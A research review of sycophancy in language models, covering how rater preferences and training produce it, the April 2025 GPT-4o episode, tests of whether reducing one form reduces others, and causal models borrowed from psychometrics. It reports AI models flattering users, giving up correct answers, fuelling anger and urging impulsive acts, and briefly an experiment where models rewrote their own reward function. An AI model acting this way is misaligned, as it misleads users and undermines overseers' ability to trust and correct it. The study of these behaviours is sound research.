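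Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they find the agreeing reply kinder or because they share the user's mistaken belief. A preference for kindness would also lead raters to favour praise and validation, but a shared belief would lead them to favour only agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Chatbot Arena's voters rate replies to their own prompts, which may help explain the 23.4% gap, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

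Raters could also teach sycophancy without preferring sycophantic replies. Most users are right about many things, and raters reasonably prefer replies that agree with them when they are right. A model trained on those choices might learn that agreement earns reward and then agree with false claims too. Several forms of sycophancy would then share a cause that removing flattering replies from the training data would not eliminate.

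### What training does with those preferences

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a single reward increases three forms of sycophancy: biased feedback on arguments, answers that shift towards the user's belief, and repetition of a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. The reward came from the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used the Claude 2 preference model in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies and the preference model picks the best. As N rose to 32, the model shifted its answers toward the user's view less and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. Repeated mistakes thus fell with one method and rose with the other, which suggests that a reward's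 effect on a form of sycophancy depends on how developers apply it. The two experiments also started from different models and used different prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar split between prompts. They tested factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, publicly available preference models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of questions, and this share was slightly higher after an objection. Best-of-N sampling then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

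However, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the whole set of questions than the previous version. This would happen if what the model learned from some prompts spread to others, but the experiment did not test that explanation. It also used only factual questions, so it does not show whether these preference models would favour praise or validation.

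*From Preference Data to Personalization* tested a reward for kind behaviour more directly, using an automated judge instead of human raters. The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric and measured how often the copies agreed with claims they should have corrected.

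After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites and 37.89% for those trained with a neutral rubric. The 2.95-point gap between the first two groups is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown from 0.34 points at step 10. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

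The researchers had picked these values for their likely effect on sycophancy, and some of the rubrics explicitly rewarded agreement. The rubric for social harmony, for instance, favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When they rewarded 20 randomly chosen values instead, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding a value can increase sycophancy when the rubric defines that value partly as agreement, but weak evidence that rewarding warmth itself does.

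The paper also leaves open whether the reward raised every form, because its published averages combine all five kinds of claim in its test set, SycoDrift. In a check before training, the judge's preferences already varied by form. Of the 50 values most closely linked to sycophancy, 86% involved emotional validation and 52% involved matching the user's opinion.

### Effects on behaviour that training did not reward

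A common disposition would be more plausible if training one kind of behaviour also changed another that was not trained. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) made such generalisation a serious concern in an early experiment that trained assistants on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, beginning with political sycophancy and then more serious kinds of cheating. A few times, the models rewrote their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. However, the later tasks may have contributed more to this result than the sycophancy did, and rewriting a reward function doesn't please a user. The experiment therefore suggests a general tendency to seek reward more than a link between forms of sycophancy.

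Warmth training is more relevant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbots' replies to be warmer, with more empathy and validating language, while trying to keep the content the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on the rewritten replies. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a training set of 3,667 pairs of messages and replies.

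The researchers then asked the models factual and medical questions, sometimes adding a false belief such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. Training on the style of replies changed how the models handled false claims, which is better evidence of a link between forms than a change produced by rewarding agreement.

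Most of the 11-point gap may have little to do with sycophancy, though. Even when the user expressed no belief, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 points higher, so a false belief added only about 3.6 points. When the user expressed sadness but suggested no answer, the gap was 11.9 points, about as large as with a false belief. It isn't obvious how a wrong answer to a medical question would please a sad user who hadn't suggested it.

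One explanation is that warmth training made the models hold their answers less firmly. They would then make more mistakes on plain questions and give in more easily when a user suggested an answer, even if their tendency to please had not grown. The models' nearly unchanged scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics are some evidence against this. But multiple-choice scores can stay the same while the correct answer's lead over the next most likely one shrinks, and nobody has reported that lead for the warm models.

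Another explanation, from Ibrahim and colleagues, is that warm language and a reluctance to contradict people occur together in the human writing that models learn from. Training a model to produce one would then make the other more likely, as in the example where a reward for compliments increased agreement. This would be a real connection between forms, but it could come from an association in the training text without a single property of the model controlling both.

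The warmth itself seems to matter. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies to the same messages rewritten in a cold, concise style, error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Instructing models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training them. All these tests used questions with correct answers, so they can't show whether the warm models also overpraised people's work or excused their conduct more often.

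### Agreeable characters and sycophantic directions

If warmth and agreement go together in the text that models learn from, asking a model to play a friendlier character should make it agree more. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested this on 13 open models with 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated its characters' agreeableness on a standard personality questionnaire, then played each character while users stated opinions and asked questions such as "Don't you agree?"

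Nine of the models agreed with users significantly more often when they played more agreeable characters. The correlation was as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. Part of the positive result is nearly true by definition, because a model that plays an accommodating person well should accommodate people.

More surprisingly, most of the models agreed less when playing a character than as an ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's average agreement score, where 1 means always agreeing, was 0.36 as an ordinary assistant but only 0.05 across all its characters. The ordinary assistant's agreement is therefore unlikely to come simply from playing an agreeable person. Shah and colleagues measured only opinion conformity, so their results don't show whether the friendlier characters would also drop correct answers or praise bad work.

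Researchers can also change a model's character without describing it in the prompt, by steering with a persona vector, an activation direction for a trait. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues took a sycophancy direction from an early pretraining checkpoint and added it to a chat model, an automated judge's sycophancy score rose by 16.07 points. The corresponding direction for "evil" raised the evil score by only 2.78 points, which could be due to chance. Because the judge gave a single score for sycophancy, the rise could reflect more agreement alone, or more praise and validation as well. Scoring each form separately would make persona vectors a much better test of whether the forms share a cause.

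### More capitulation without a reward for agreement

Training can also increase a form of sycophancy when the preference data contain no obvious reward for it. Preference optimisation more than doubled how often OLMo 3 gave in to bare objections, although Blank and colleagues found little sign that the preference pairs rewarded agreement. The pairs even favoured judging users' claims by their truth, which should prevent sycophancy. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's true claim, that reply was preferred 87.3% of the time, whereas replies that endorsed a false claim usually lost.

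The researchers looked for a small set of training examples that might explain the rise in capitulation. Only 11 conversations contained a factual correction from the user, and none showed the model giving up a correct answer. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most closely linked to capitulation did not reduce it. Six other training methods that contrast preferred with rejected replies raised capitulation at least as much as DPO did. The pairs of preferred and rejected replies seem to have passed on a difference between the models that wrote them, through many small features of the writing.

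Blank and colleagues measured only answers to multiple-choice questions, so they could not tell whether praise also increased. The closest evidence is the stage-by-stage scores for OLMo 3, where one round of preference optimisation increased validation and indirectness but reduced acceptance of the user's framing. If the training strengthened a single disposition, something else must have reduced acceptance of the framing.

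Blank and colleagues also compared system prompts for OLMo 3 before preference optimisation. One prompt described the model as "extremely sycophantic" and told it to agree with users, validate their opinions and tell them what they wanted to hear. This raised capitulation by only 0.8 points. Another told the model to yield to social pressure and change its answer when someone disputed it, which raised capitulation from 22.6% to 38.6%.

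A model that treated all the forms as one trait should have given in more under the first prompt. However, the test required a very short answer, which left no room for flattery or sympathy, and the prompt that worked described the tested behaviour almost exactly. The result shows that describing a model as sycophantic does not necessarily produce every form, but the model may have taken the word to refer mainly to tone.

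### The GPT-4o episode

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 is the best-known case of several forms of sycophancy appearing together in a widely used chatbot. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

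*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first account, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result. OpenAI later added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce more sycophancy. The episode therefore fits the argument that a reward for approval raises several forms of sycophancy at once.

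It also fits other explanations, because OpenAI changed several things at once. According to the passage Willison quotes, the update included changes to memory and fresher data as well as user feedback. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Memory could have contributed without any new preference for flattery, since some models validate users much more when they have a profile of the user.

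Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes another part of OpenAI's explanation, that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If that signal had been restraining flattery, validation and reckless encouragement, weakening it would have let all three increase at once, even if they were separate habits that had different origins and used different parts of the model.

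OpenAI's list also describes complaints and observations, without giving rates for each form before and after the update. People who noticed the flattery may have started looking for other kinds of sycophancy, including some that were already common. The list mostly covers emotional and social behaviour, so it does not show that the model also became more likely to abandon correct answers.

To separate the effects of the three changes, OpenAI would have to train a version of the model with each of the eight possible combinations. Researchers could then score every form of sycophancy in each version. If the thumbs-up reward alone raised praise, validation and capitulation together, that would be strong evidence of a common cause in training. Researchers would still need to find out whether the model had learned one disposition from that reward or several habits that each happened to earn it.

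## Does reducing one form reduce the others?

If a single reward can increase several forms of sycophancy, training a model against one form might also reduce others. Testing this is easier than retracing what happened to GPT-4o, because researchers choose the intervention themselves. They have published many methods for reducing sycophancy, but have tested most of them only on the form each was meant to reduce.

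### What a transfer test needs

Suppose a developer trains a model to keep its correct answers when users object. To test whether this also reduces other forms of sycophancy, the developer can first confirm that the model gives in less often, then compare a form that the training did not target, such as inflated feedback, on the same prompts before and after training.

Lower scores on both forms of sycophancy would not be enough to show that they share a disposition, because a model that has only become blunter will look less sycophantic on almost any test. Researchers also have to check whether the model's general style has changed and whether it still agrees with users who are right. They need to measure its accuracy too, because a model that has lost factual knowledge can't maintain a correct answer when a user disputes it.

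Researchers often say that a method "generalises", which can mean three things. A model trained to resist objections to its answers about geography might also resist objections about chemistry, which is transfer to new questions. A model trained with users who ask "Are you sure?" might also resist users who plead or cite a professor, which is transfer to new pressures. Either model might also start telling poets that their poems are weak, which is transfer to a different form of sycophancy. This third kind of transfer bears most directly on whether the forms share a disposition.

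### From facts to opinions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an early positive result in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They trained four of Google's Flan-PaLM models on simple claims with a known answer, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, a user with an invented biography agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the correct response depended only on whether the claim was true. The researchers removed claims that a model got wrong when the prompt left out the user's opinion, because training on them might teach the model to answer at random.

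The training targeted in-prompt deference, but it also reduced opinion conformity. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. On false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, the three larger models had followed users who endorsed the sum, but after training they rejected it almost every time. The smallest model began to agree with all the false sums.

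This is transfer to a different form, although the training and test prompts were very similar. In both, a user gives a name and a profession, states a view on a claim, and asks the model to choose "(A) Agree" or "(B) Disagree". A model could learn to ignore the biography in prompts of this kind and remain just as deferential in ordinary conversation. A model could also get a perfect score on the sums by disagreeing with every one. Wei and colleagues tried to add correct sums but found that the models could not reliably recognise them as correct, even when the user gave no opinion. They did not test capitulation, feedback, praise or validation.

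Training against capitulation has had much less effect on how often models agree with users' opinions. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* trained Llama-2-13B to keep its correct answers and revise its wrong ones when a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The method, pinpoint tuning, changed only the 64 attention heads that most affected the reply. The share of correct answers that the model kept rose from 19% to 87%. On the three sets of opinion questions that Wei and colleagues used, the share of answers matching the user's view fell from 83.5% to 81.3%.

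The paper counts this as generalisation beyond the training data, and the change is in the right direction, but a two-point fall is tiny compared with a 68-point gain. The limited number of heads trained does not explain the small fall, because training the whole model on the same data lowered opinion conformity only to 80.7%. The chosen heads were not essential to the main result either, since training 64 randomly chosen heads raised the share of correct answers kept to 74% on average.

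*A Few Bad Neurons* covers more forms of sycophancy. It trained two Gemma-2 models to answer factual questions correctly when the user had stated a false belief, such as that the German artists of Die Brücke were Impressionists. The training changed only about 3% of the neurons in certain layers. The table gives the scores before and after training. In every row, a higher score means more sycophancy.

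| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Picking Sides | −0.28 → 0.23 | 1.21 → 0.42 |
| Mirroring | 4.39 → 2.68 | 4.25 → 1.80 |
| Attribution Bias | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.98 → 0.54 |
| Delusion Acceptance | 2.90 → 3.30 | 3.00 → 3.43 |
| Open-ended sycophancy | 37% → 37% | 33% → 44% |
| Opinions on language research | 91% → 50% | 99% → 83% |
| Opinions on philosophy | 90% → 50% | 99% → 61% |
| Opinions on politics | 50% → 80% | 74% → 86% |

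Mirroring fell substantially in both models, as did conformity on language research and philosophy, so the effect seems to have extended partly to opinions. But conformity on politics rose in both, although the paper's summary lists it among the scores that fell. A score of 50% means that the user's view no longer predicts the answer, either because the model answers independently or because it keeps choosing the same letter. The open-ended test is too small to show much, since the published percentages match a change from 9 to 12 of 27 items in the larger model.

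The paper doesn't report scores after training for general ability or for the kind of factual prompt used in training. Without knowing how much the targeted form of sycophancy fell, we can't say how much of that reduction carried over to anything else. Delusion Acceptance, the test closest to accepting a false belief, got slightly worse in both models.

The same paper also tried the two older methods on Gemma. Wei and colleagues' training data cut the smaller model's mirroring score from 4.39 to −0.36 but raised the larger model's from 4.25 to 5.22. It left the larger model's answers to opinion questions almost unchanged. Pinpoint tuning barely changed either model's opinion scores, which agrees with the original result in Llama-2. But the paper does not report whether pinpoint tuning reduced capitulation in Gemma, and if it didn't, the result cannot show whether such a reduction carries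 over to opinion questions.

### Among the social forms

Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B against validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, one at a time. For each form, they paired a reply that showed it with one that did not, and preferred whichever matched how people had answered the same request, so that the training did not simply penalize warmth. The table shows the scores on general advice, in percentage points above the human rate.

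| Trained against | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | 73 | 30 |
| Validation | −12 | 36 | 27 |
| Indirectness | 6 | −4 | 18 |
| Framing | 53 | 67 | 32 |

Training against validation halved indirectness, and training against indirectness removed most of the excess validation. This is the clearest case in these studies of training against one form of sycophancy reducing another.

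A single disposition could explain this effect, but so could the choice of training pairs. The two replies in a pair could come from different models, and the researchers did not match them on the other forms of sycophancy. Across the models' replies to these requests, validation and indirectness had a correlation of 0.19, so replies that validated less also tended to be slightly more direct. Training against validation would therefore have rewarded some directness too. The correlation is weak, but preference optimisation can amplify small differences. The model trained against validation also validated only about 10% of users, less than half the human rate, which looks more like a blunter manner than better judgement. Training on pairs that differ in validation but are equally direct would show how much of the effect remains.

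Training against framing did not reduce framing, so its small effects on the other two forms are weak evidence about transfer. Before training, the model left the user's assumption unchallenged 32 points more often than the 50% baseline. Oddly, this gap fell to 11 points after training against validation but rose to 35 after training against framing.

The effects on moral verdicts are mostly impossible to interpret. The model trained against indirectness cleared both sides of a conflict 75% of the time, up from 68%. The models trained against validation and framing did so 10% of the time or less, but only because they failed to give a permitted verdict on at least one side in 79% or more of the conflicts. Cheng and colleagues also trained four models to apply particular values to everyday dilemmas. Training on responsibility cut how often the model endorsed both sides from 69% to 23%, while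 training on honesty cut it only to 59%. They report no scores for validation, indirectness or framing in these models.

Another of their methods comes closer to intervening on a suspected common cause. If models flatter to protect the user's self-image, removing the user from the story should reduce every form of sycophancy. The researchers rewrote the prompts in the third person, changing "I" to "someone" or "he". On posts by writers at fault, the eleven models' average excess validation fell from 50 to 38 points and indirectness from 57 to 39, but acceptance of the framing rose from 34 to 44. The models also told both sides of a conflict they were not at fault slightly more often, in 54% of cases instead of 48%. The rewriting did not fully remove the user, though, because models often still addressed their advice to "you".

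They also told models to hold back on each form "when it is appropriate to do so". The instruction about validation made GPT-4o more validating, raising it from 56 to 71 points above the human rate on general advice. The instruction about framing made it challenge almost everyone's framing, and its rate of accepting the framing fell from 34 points above the human rate to 58 below. These results show that an instruction can backfire or overcorrect, but each instruction was tested only on the form it targeted, so they don't show whether reducing one form reduces the others.

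### From facts to social forms

Cheng and colleagues also tested two Llama models that other researchers had steered to be more truthful, using a probe based on TruthfulQA. Steering for truthfulness reduces factual sycophancy, so if social sycophancy also fell, the effect would have carried over between the two least similar forms. In the 8-billion-parameter model, excess validation on general advice fell only from 59 to 56 points. In the 70-billion-parameter model it fell from 56 to 18, but framing stayed about the same (30 and 28), and the model became less likely to question doubtful statements.

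The fall in the larger model could reflect real transfer or poorer replies. The published quality scores don't show which, because they are identical on all eleven measures for this model and the unsteered model with third-person prompts. This match is probably a copying error.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) report the most complete transfer test so far. They looked for weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, whose removal would make sycophantic replies less likely. They collected 512 cases in which a model gave in to the user on a factual question, half after the user named a wrong answer and half after the user only expressed doubt. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, out of several billion, to zero.

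In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the rate of giving way from 57% to 38% on new questions of the same kind, and from 59% to 39% on questions that the researchers had not used in the selection. The rate also fell under new kinds of pressure, from 90% to 55% when the user argued for the wrong answer and from 85% to 49% when the user pushed back after the model had replied. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location changed these rates by less than half a percentage point.

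The effect did not extend to the other forms. Positive feedback on users' work averaged 49.4% before and 49.9% after, and the average of validation, indirectness and framing fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. Shapira and colleagues report no consistent evidence of a shared mechanism.

Their tests could easily have missed a modest effect. The published percentages are consistent with samples as small as 22 arguments and 28 poems, and removing random weights moved the score for arguments by nine points. The social scores were so close to 100% that a weaker tendency to validate users might not have changed them. But if feedback had become less positive by as much as factual deference fell, the tests should have shown it, at least for users' mathematics, which had the largest sample. Feedback on mathematics became more positive, with the score rising from 47% to 57%.

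Shapira and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this result. They gave four recent Claude and GPT models questions with a wrong answer attached and varied who endorsed it. An expert or a reference work swayed the models far more often than the user did. The models were also about as likely to follow the user's wrong answer when told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the reply. If a model follows a false claim mainly because it treats claims as evidence, there is little reason to expect that correcting this would also make it less complimentary. The models do seem to favour the user somewhat, since an unsupported claim influenced them more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

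A general instruction against sycophancy can reduce several forms at once, but which forms it reduces varies by model. In Llama, one such system prompt cut the rate of giving way on facts from 57% to 22% and positive feedback from 49% to 25%, but raised the rate of validation in replies to requests for advice from 88% to 97%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same prompt barely changed the rate of giving way on facts (51% to 48%) but cut positive feedback on arguments from 50% to 27%. The prompt also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 57% to 36%, whereas removing the 1,000 weights had left it almost unchanged.

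### Overcorrection

A less sycophantic model may simply be less responsive to correction in general. Shapira and colleagues found that the weights they removed also helped models accept good corrections. When Llama had answered wrongly and a reliable source supplied the right answer, removing the weights cut the shift in log-odds towards that answer by 53%, from 6.14 to 2.86. It cut the shift towards a wrong answer from the user by only 35%. The balance was better in Qwen, where the shift towards the right answer fell by 25% and the shift towards the user's wrong answer fell by 42%.

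*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with training. In one example, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, and the user supplies a note showing that Max Bruch wrote it. The model should change its answer here, but not when the user offers only doubt. The researchers used DPO to train four models to keep correct answers under pressure, then used four sets of questions to test how well the models resisted pressure and how well they accepted valid corrections.

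Three of the models gave way less often on all four sets, but on three of the four sets each model also became worse at using evidence in at least one of two tests. The largest loss came when Llama-3.1-8B was checking facts. The share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 33 points, but the share of mistakes it corrected when given a note with the evidence fell by 54 points. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had rarely given way to begin with, and the training made it give way more. When Ma and colleagues rewarded both resistance and updating, every model still had at least one set on which the two did not improve together.

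The trade-off does not seem inevitable. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when models have to reply briefly, but not when they have room to finish reasoning. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in six models without making them less responsive to real evidence. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired.

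Overcorrection can also make a model vague. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy reduced the rate of errors matching the user's false belief by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao also moved from a correct answer to an uncertain one in more than a fifth of cases, which a test that counted only agreement with the user would miss.

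Stubbornness can also look like transfer, because it reduces both capitulation and opinion conformity. Wei and colleagues found no loss on MMLU, and pinpoint tuning left most of Llama-2-13B's abilities intact, but these tests don't measure whether a model still accepts a good correction.

### What GPT-5 shows

Whether OpenAI's changes to GPT-5 transferred to the behaviors *ELEPHANT* measures depends on where the scores started, so the high scores that Ye and colleagues cite do not show that the changes failed to transfer. The nearest available comparison is with GPT-4o, and GPT-5 scored lower on several social forms of sycophancy. It validated users less on general advice and cleared both sides of a conflict less often. On general advice, it was also indirect less often (32 points above the human rate, against 78 for GPT-4o) and accepted the user's framing less often (22 points against 34).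 However, GPT-5 accepted the framing more often than GPT-4o when the writer was at fault, and it let more doubtful statements pass.

Even this pattern is weak evidence about transfer. GPT-5 was trained differently from GPT-4o and is more capable, and OpenAI did not release a version of GPT-5 without the changes aimed at sycophancy. If those changes included training on examples of excessive validation, the lower validation score would be a direct effect of that training. If they covered only factual agreement, the lower score might come from transfer or from something else that OpenAI changed.

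### Failed transfer and untested transfer

The table sets out what each study targeted and measured.

| Study | Form targeted | Change in that form | Change in other forms | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | In-prompt deference | Much lower in three models, higher in one | Opinion conformity somewhat lower | None found on MMLU |
| *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* | Capitulation to bare objections | Much lower | Opinion conformity almost unchanged | Coding slightly worse in Llama-2-13B |
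| *A Few Bad Neurons* | In-prompt deference | Not reported | Mirroring lower; political conformity and delusion acceptance higher | Not reported |
| Cheng and colleagues | Validation | Below the human rate | Indirectness halved; framing slightly lower | Moral verdicts missing |
| Cheng and colleagues | Indirectness | Near the human rate | Validation much lower; framing lower | More verdicts clearing both sides |
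| Shapira and colleagues | In-prompt deference and capitulation | About a third lower in Llama | No consistent change in feedback or social sycophancy | Less updating from reliable sources |
| Ma and colleagues | Capitulation | Lower in three models, higher in one | Not measured | Less updating on evidence |

A result shows failed transfer only if the targeted form fell and another measured form could have fallen but didn't. The pinpoint tuning results meet these conditions for opinion conformity. The results from removing weights meet them for inflated feedback, though with small samples. The results from training against framing don't meet them, because framing never fell.

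Most of the possible tests have not been run. None of these studies trained a model specifically against sycophantic praise or inflated feedback. None trained a model against a social form and then checked whether it still abandoned correct answers, so all the evidence about transfer between factual and social sycophancy comes from training against the factual form and measuring the social one. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering praise left agreement largely unchanged, but steering one direction in a trained model is a much narrower change than retraining it.

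## What would one cause, or several, imply for testing and correcting models?

Researchers have not run most of the transfer tests, so a developer deciding what to test and train on has to assume how the forms of sycophancy are related. The developer could leave some forms uncorrected by assuming a single cause, or build six sets of training data when one would have been enough by assuming separate causes.

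Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence and depression, which they also measure through sets of related scores. Their models of what might explain such scores also apply to language models.

### Five causal structures

Let C be a model's level of answer capitulation and P its level of sycophantic praise, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. In the equations below, e stands for whatever else affects a score.

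A single disposition, F, might drive both forms:

C = aF + e₁ and P = bF + e₂

The numbers a and b, called loadings, measure how strongly each form depends on F. Psychologists call this a reflective model because the scores reflect their cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares it to mediocre thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because they all depend on the temperature. In the strict version, anything that systematically changes C or P does so by changing F.

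A common tendency might instead act alongside causes specific to each form:

C = aF + S₁ + e₁ and P = bF + S₂ + e₂

Here S₁ might be a habit of apologising when challenged, and S₂ a habit of opening replies with a compliment. *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology* (Pettersson, 2023) describes models of this kind for mental illness, in which a general factor raises the risk of every disorder and specific factors distinguish disorders such as anxiety and drug abuse from each other.

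The forms might also have separate mechanisms that one training pressure, T, strengthened together:

S₁ = aT + u₁ and S₂ = bT + u₂

T could be how strongly training rewarded pleasing replies, while u₁ and u₂ represent other influences on each mechanism. The equations look like those for a single disposition, but T describes the model's training, so once training ends, the model contains no shared part to adjust.

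One form might cause another:

P = kC + e₂

For example, a model that has just conceded a point may then congratulate the user on a good catch. The influence could also run the other way, since a reply that opens with "What a sharp observation" is less likely to continue with a correction. *Deconstructing the construct* (Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues, 2013) proposes this kind of network for depression. In this account, symptoms cause one another, as when lack of sleep causes fatigue, and depression is the system of these links rather than an underlying illness that produces the symptoms.

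Finally, "sycophancy" might be a label for unrelated behaviours:

score = (C + P) / 2

The score then depends on the forms, like the cost-of-living index described earlier, and explains neither of them. Psychologists call this a formative model.

### The same correlation, different transfer

Suppose capitulation loads on a common factor at 0.7 and praise at 0.5. If they have nothing else in common, their correlation across models is the product of the loadings, 0.35. Lowering the factor by one standard deviation lowers capitulation by 0.7 standard deviations and praise by 0.5. Reducing only the habit of apologising lowers capitulation but not praise.

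Suppose instead that there is no common factor, but capitulation causes praise with a strength of k = 0.35. The correlation is again 0.35. Lowering capitulation by 0.7 lowers praise by 0.35 × 0.7, or about 0.25, but lowering praise does not change capitulation. The table compares the structures.

| Structure | Change in praise when capitulation falls by 0.7 | Change in capitulation when praise falls by 0.5 |
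|---|---|---|
| One disposition | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Common tendency plus specific causes | Between 0 and −0.5 | Between 0 and −0.7 |
| Separate mechanisms, one training pressure | 0 if the developer repairs the finished model; −0.5 if it retrains with less pressure | 0 or −0.7, likewise |
| Capitulation causes praise | −0.25 | 0 |
| Label over unrelated behaviours | 0 | 0 |

The first four structures can all produce a correlation of 0.35. Under the label, the expected correlation is zero, though a small sample of models could show 0.35 by chance.

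Measuring more forms of sycophancy does not necessarily show whether they share a cause. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a network in which all abilities support one another equally produces exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) shows that a common cause, mutual influence and selection can be statistically indistinguishable in yes-or-no data.

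Companies' choices about which models to release can create a correlation between unrelated behaviours. Suppose capitulation and praise are unrelated, each is either high or low, and all four combinations are equally common among the models that companies build. If companies withhold every model that is high on both, the two behaviours will have a correlation of −0.5 among the released models.

Interventions can distinguish between causal structures that fit the same correlations. In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) prove that if influences can affect a set of scores only through a single factor, anything that changes the scores must change them in proportion to their loadings. In the example, praise must change by five-sevenths as much as capitulation. An intervention that changes one and not the other rules out a single cause,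 however well a one-factor model fits the correlations.

A widely used life-satisfaction questionnaire with five statements had seemed to measure one thing. People who agreed with four of the statements were less likely to die in the next four years, but agreement with the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had almost no connection with survival. Applied to data from 12,135 people, the test firmly rejected a single underlying cause.

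Cheng and colleagues' experiment, which trained copies of Llama-3-8B against separate social forms of sycophancy, allows a rough version of this test. The copy trained against validation ended 18 points lower on validation than the copy trained against indirectness, but 40 points higher on indirectness. A single disposition could not produce that result, because the copy with less of it should have scored lower on both. This rules out a strict single cause for these two forms in this model. However, each kind of training lowered both forms, which could be because they share a common tendency as well as having specific causes, or because one form affects the other.

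If a correction for one kind of sycophancy doesn't reduce the others, that is weaker evidence about a common tendency than if it does, because the correction may not have acted on that tendency. In a comparable case from research on human intelligence, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11, and who took ten cognitive tests at about 70. Scores on the ten tests all correlated positively, and a single general factor described them well. Yet the best-fitting model linked years of schooling directly to seven of the tests, with no path through the general factor. The study was observational, so it can't establish what schooling caused.

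Likewise, training a model not to capitulate could change only its habit of apologising and leave a real common tendency in place. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* offers another reading of the schooling result. If the general factor emerges from skills that influence one another, education can improve only those skills, because there is no separate general ability.

### One score or a profile

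If a single disposition drives every form of sycophancy, one score summarises them well. Averaging several tests would reduce noise, and a developer could skip the forms that are expensive to measure. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a strict standard from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test validly measures an attribute only if differences in the attribute cause the differences in the scores. An average of unrelated behaviours fails that standard, though it may still be a convenient summary.

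If the varieties of sycophancy share a common tendency but also have specific causes, an overall score and a profile of scores for each variety would serve different purposes. Pettersson argues that a general factor reliably measures a patient's overall distress, while the specific factors may better distinguish patients with different problems. Similarly, a general sycophancy score could help a company choose between models, and its engineers could use the profile to identify what to repair.

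A single score would still miss a lot. At a correlation of 0.35, a model two standard deviations above average on capitulation should be about 0.7 standard deviations above average on praise. But if the scores are normally distributed, it has a 23% chance of being below average on praise.

If one training pressure shapes several separate mechanisms, an overall sycophancy score would be useful mainly for comparing training methods. A high average would suggest that a company rewards pleasing replies too strongly, but testers would need a separate score for each form of sycophancy to see which mechanisms need repair in a particular model. If one form can cause another, testers would also need to record the order in which they appear in a conversation, because a compliment after a concession may have a different cause from one at the start.

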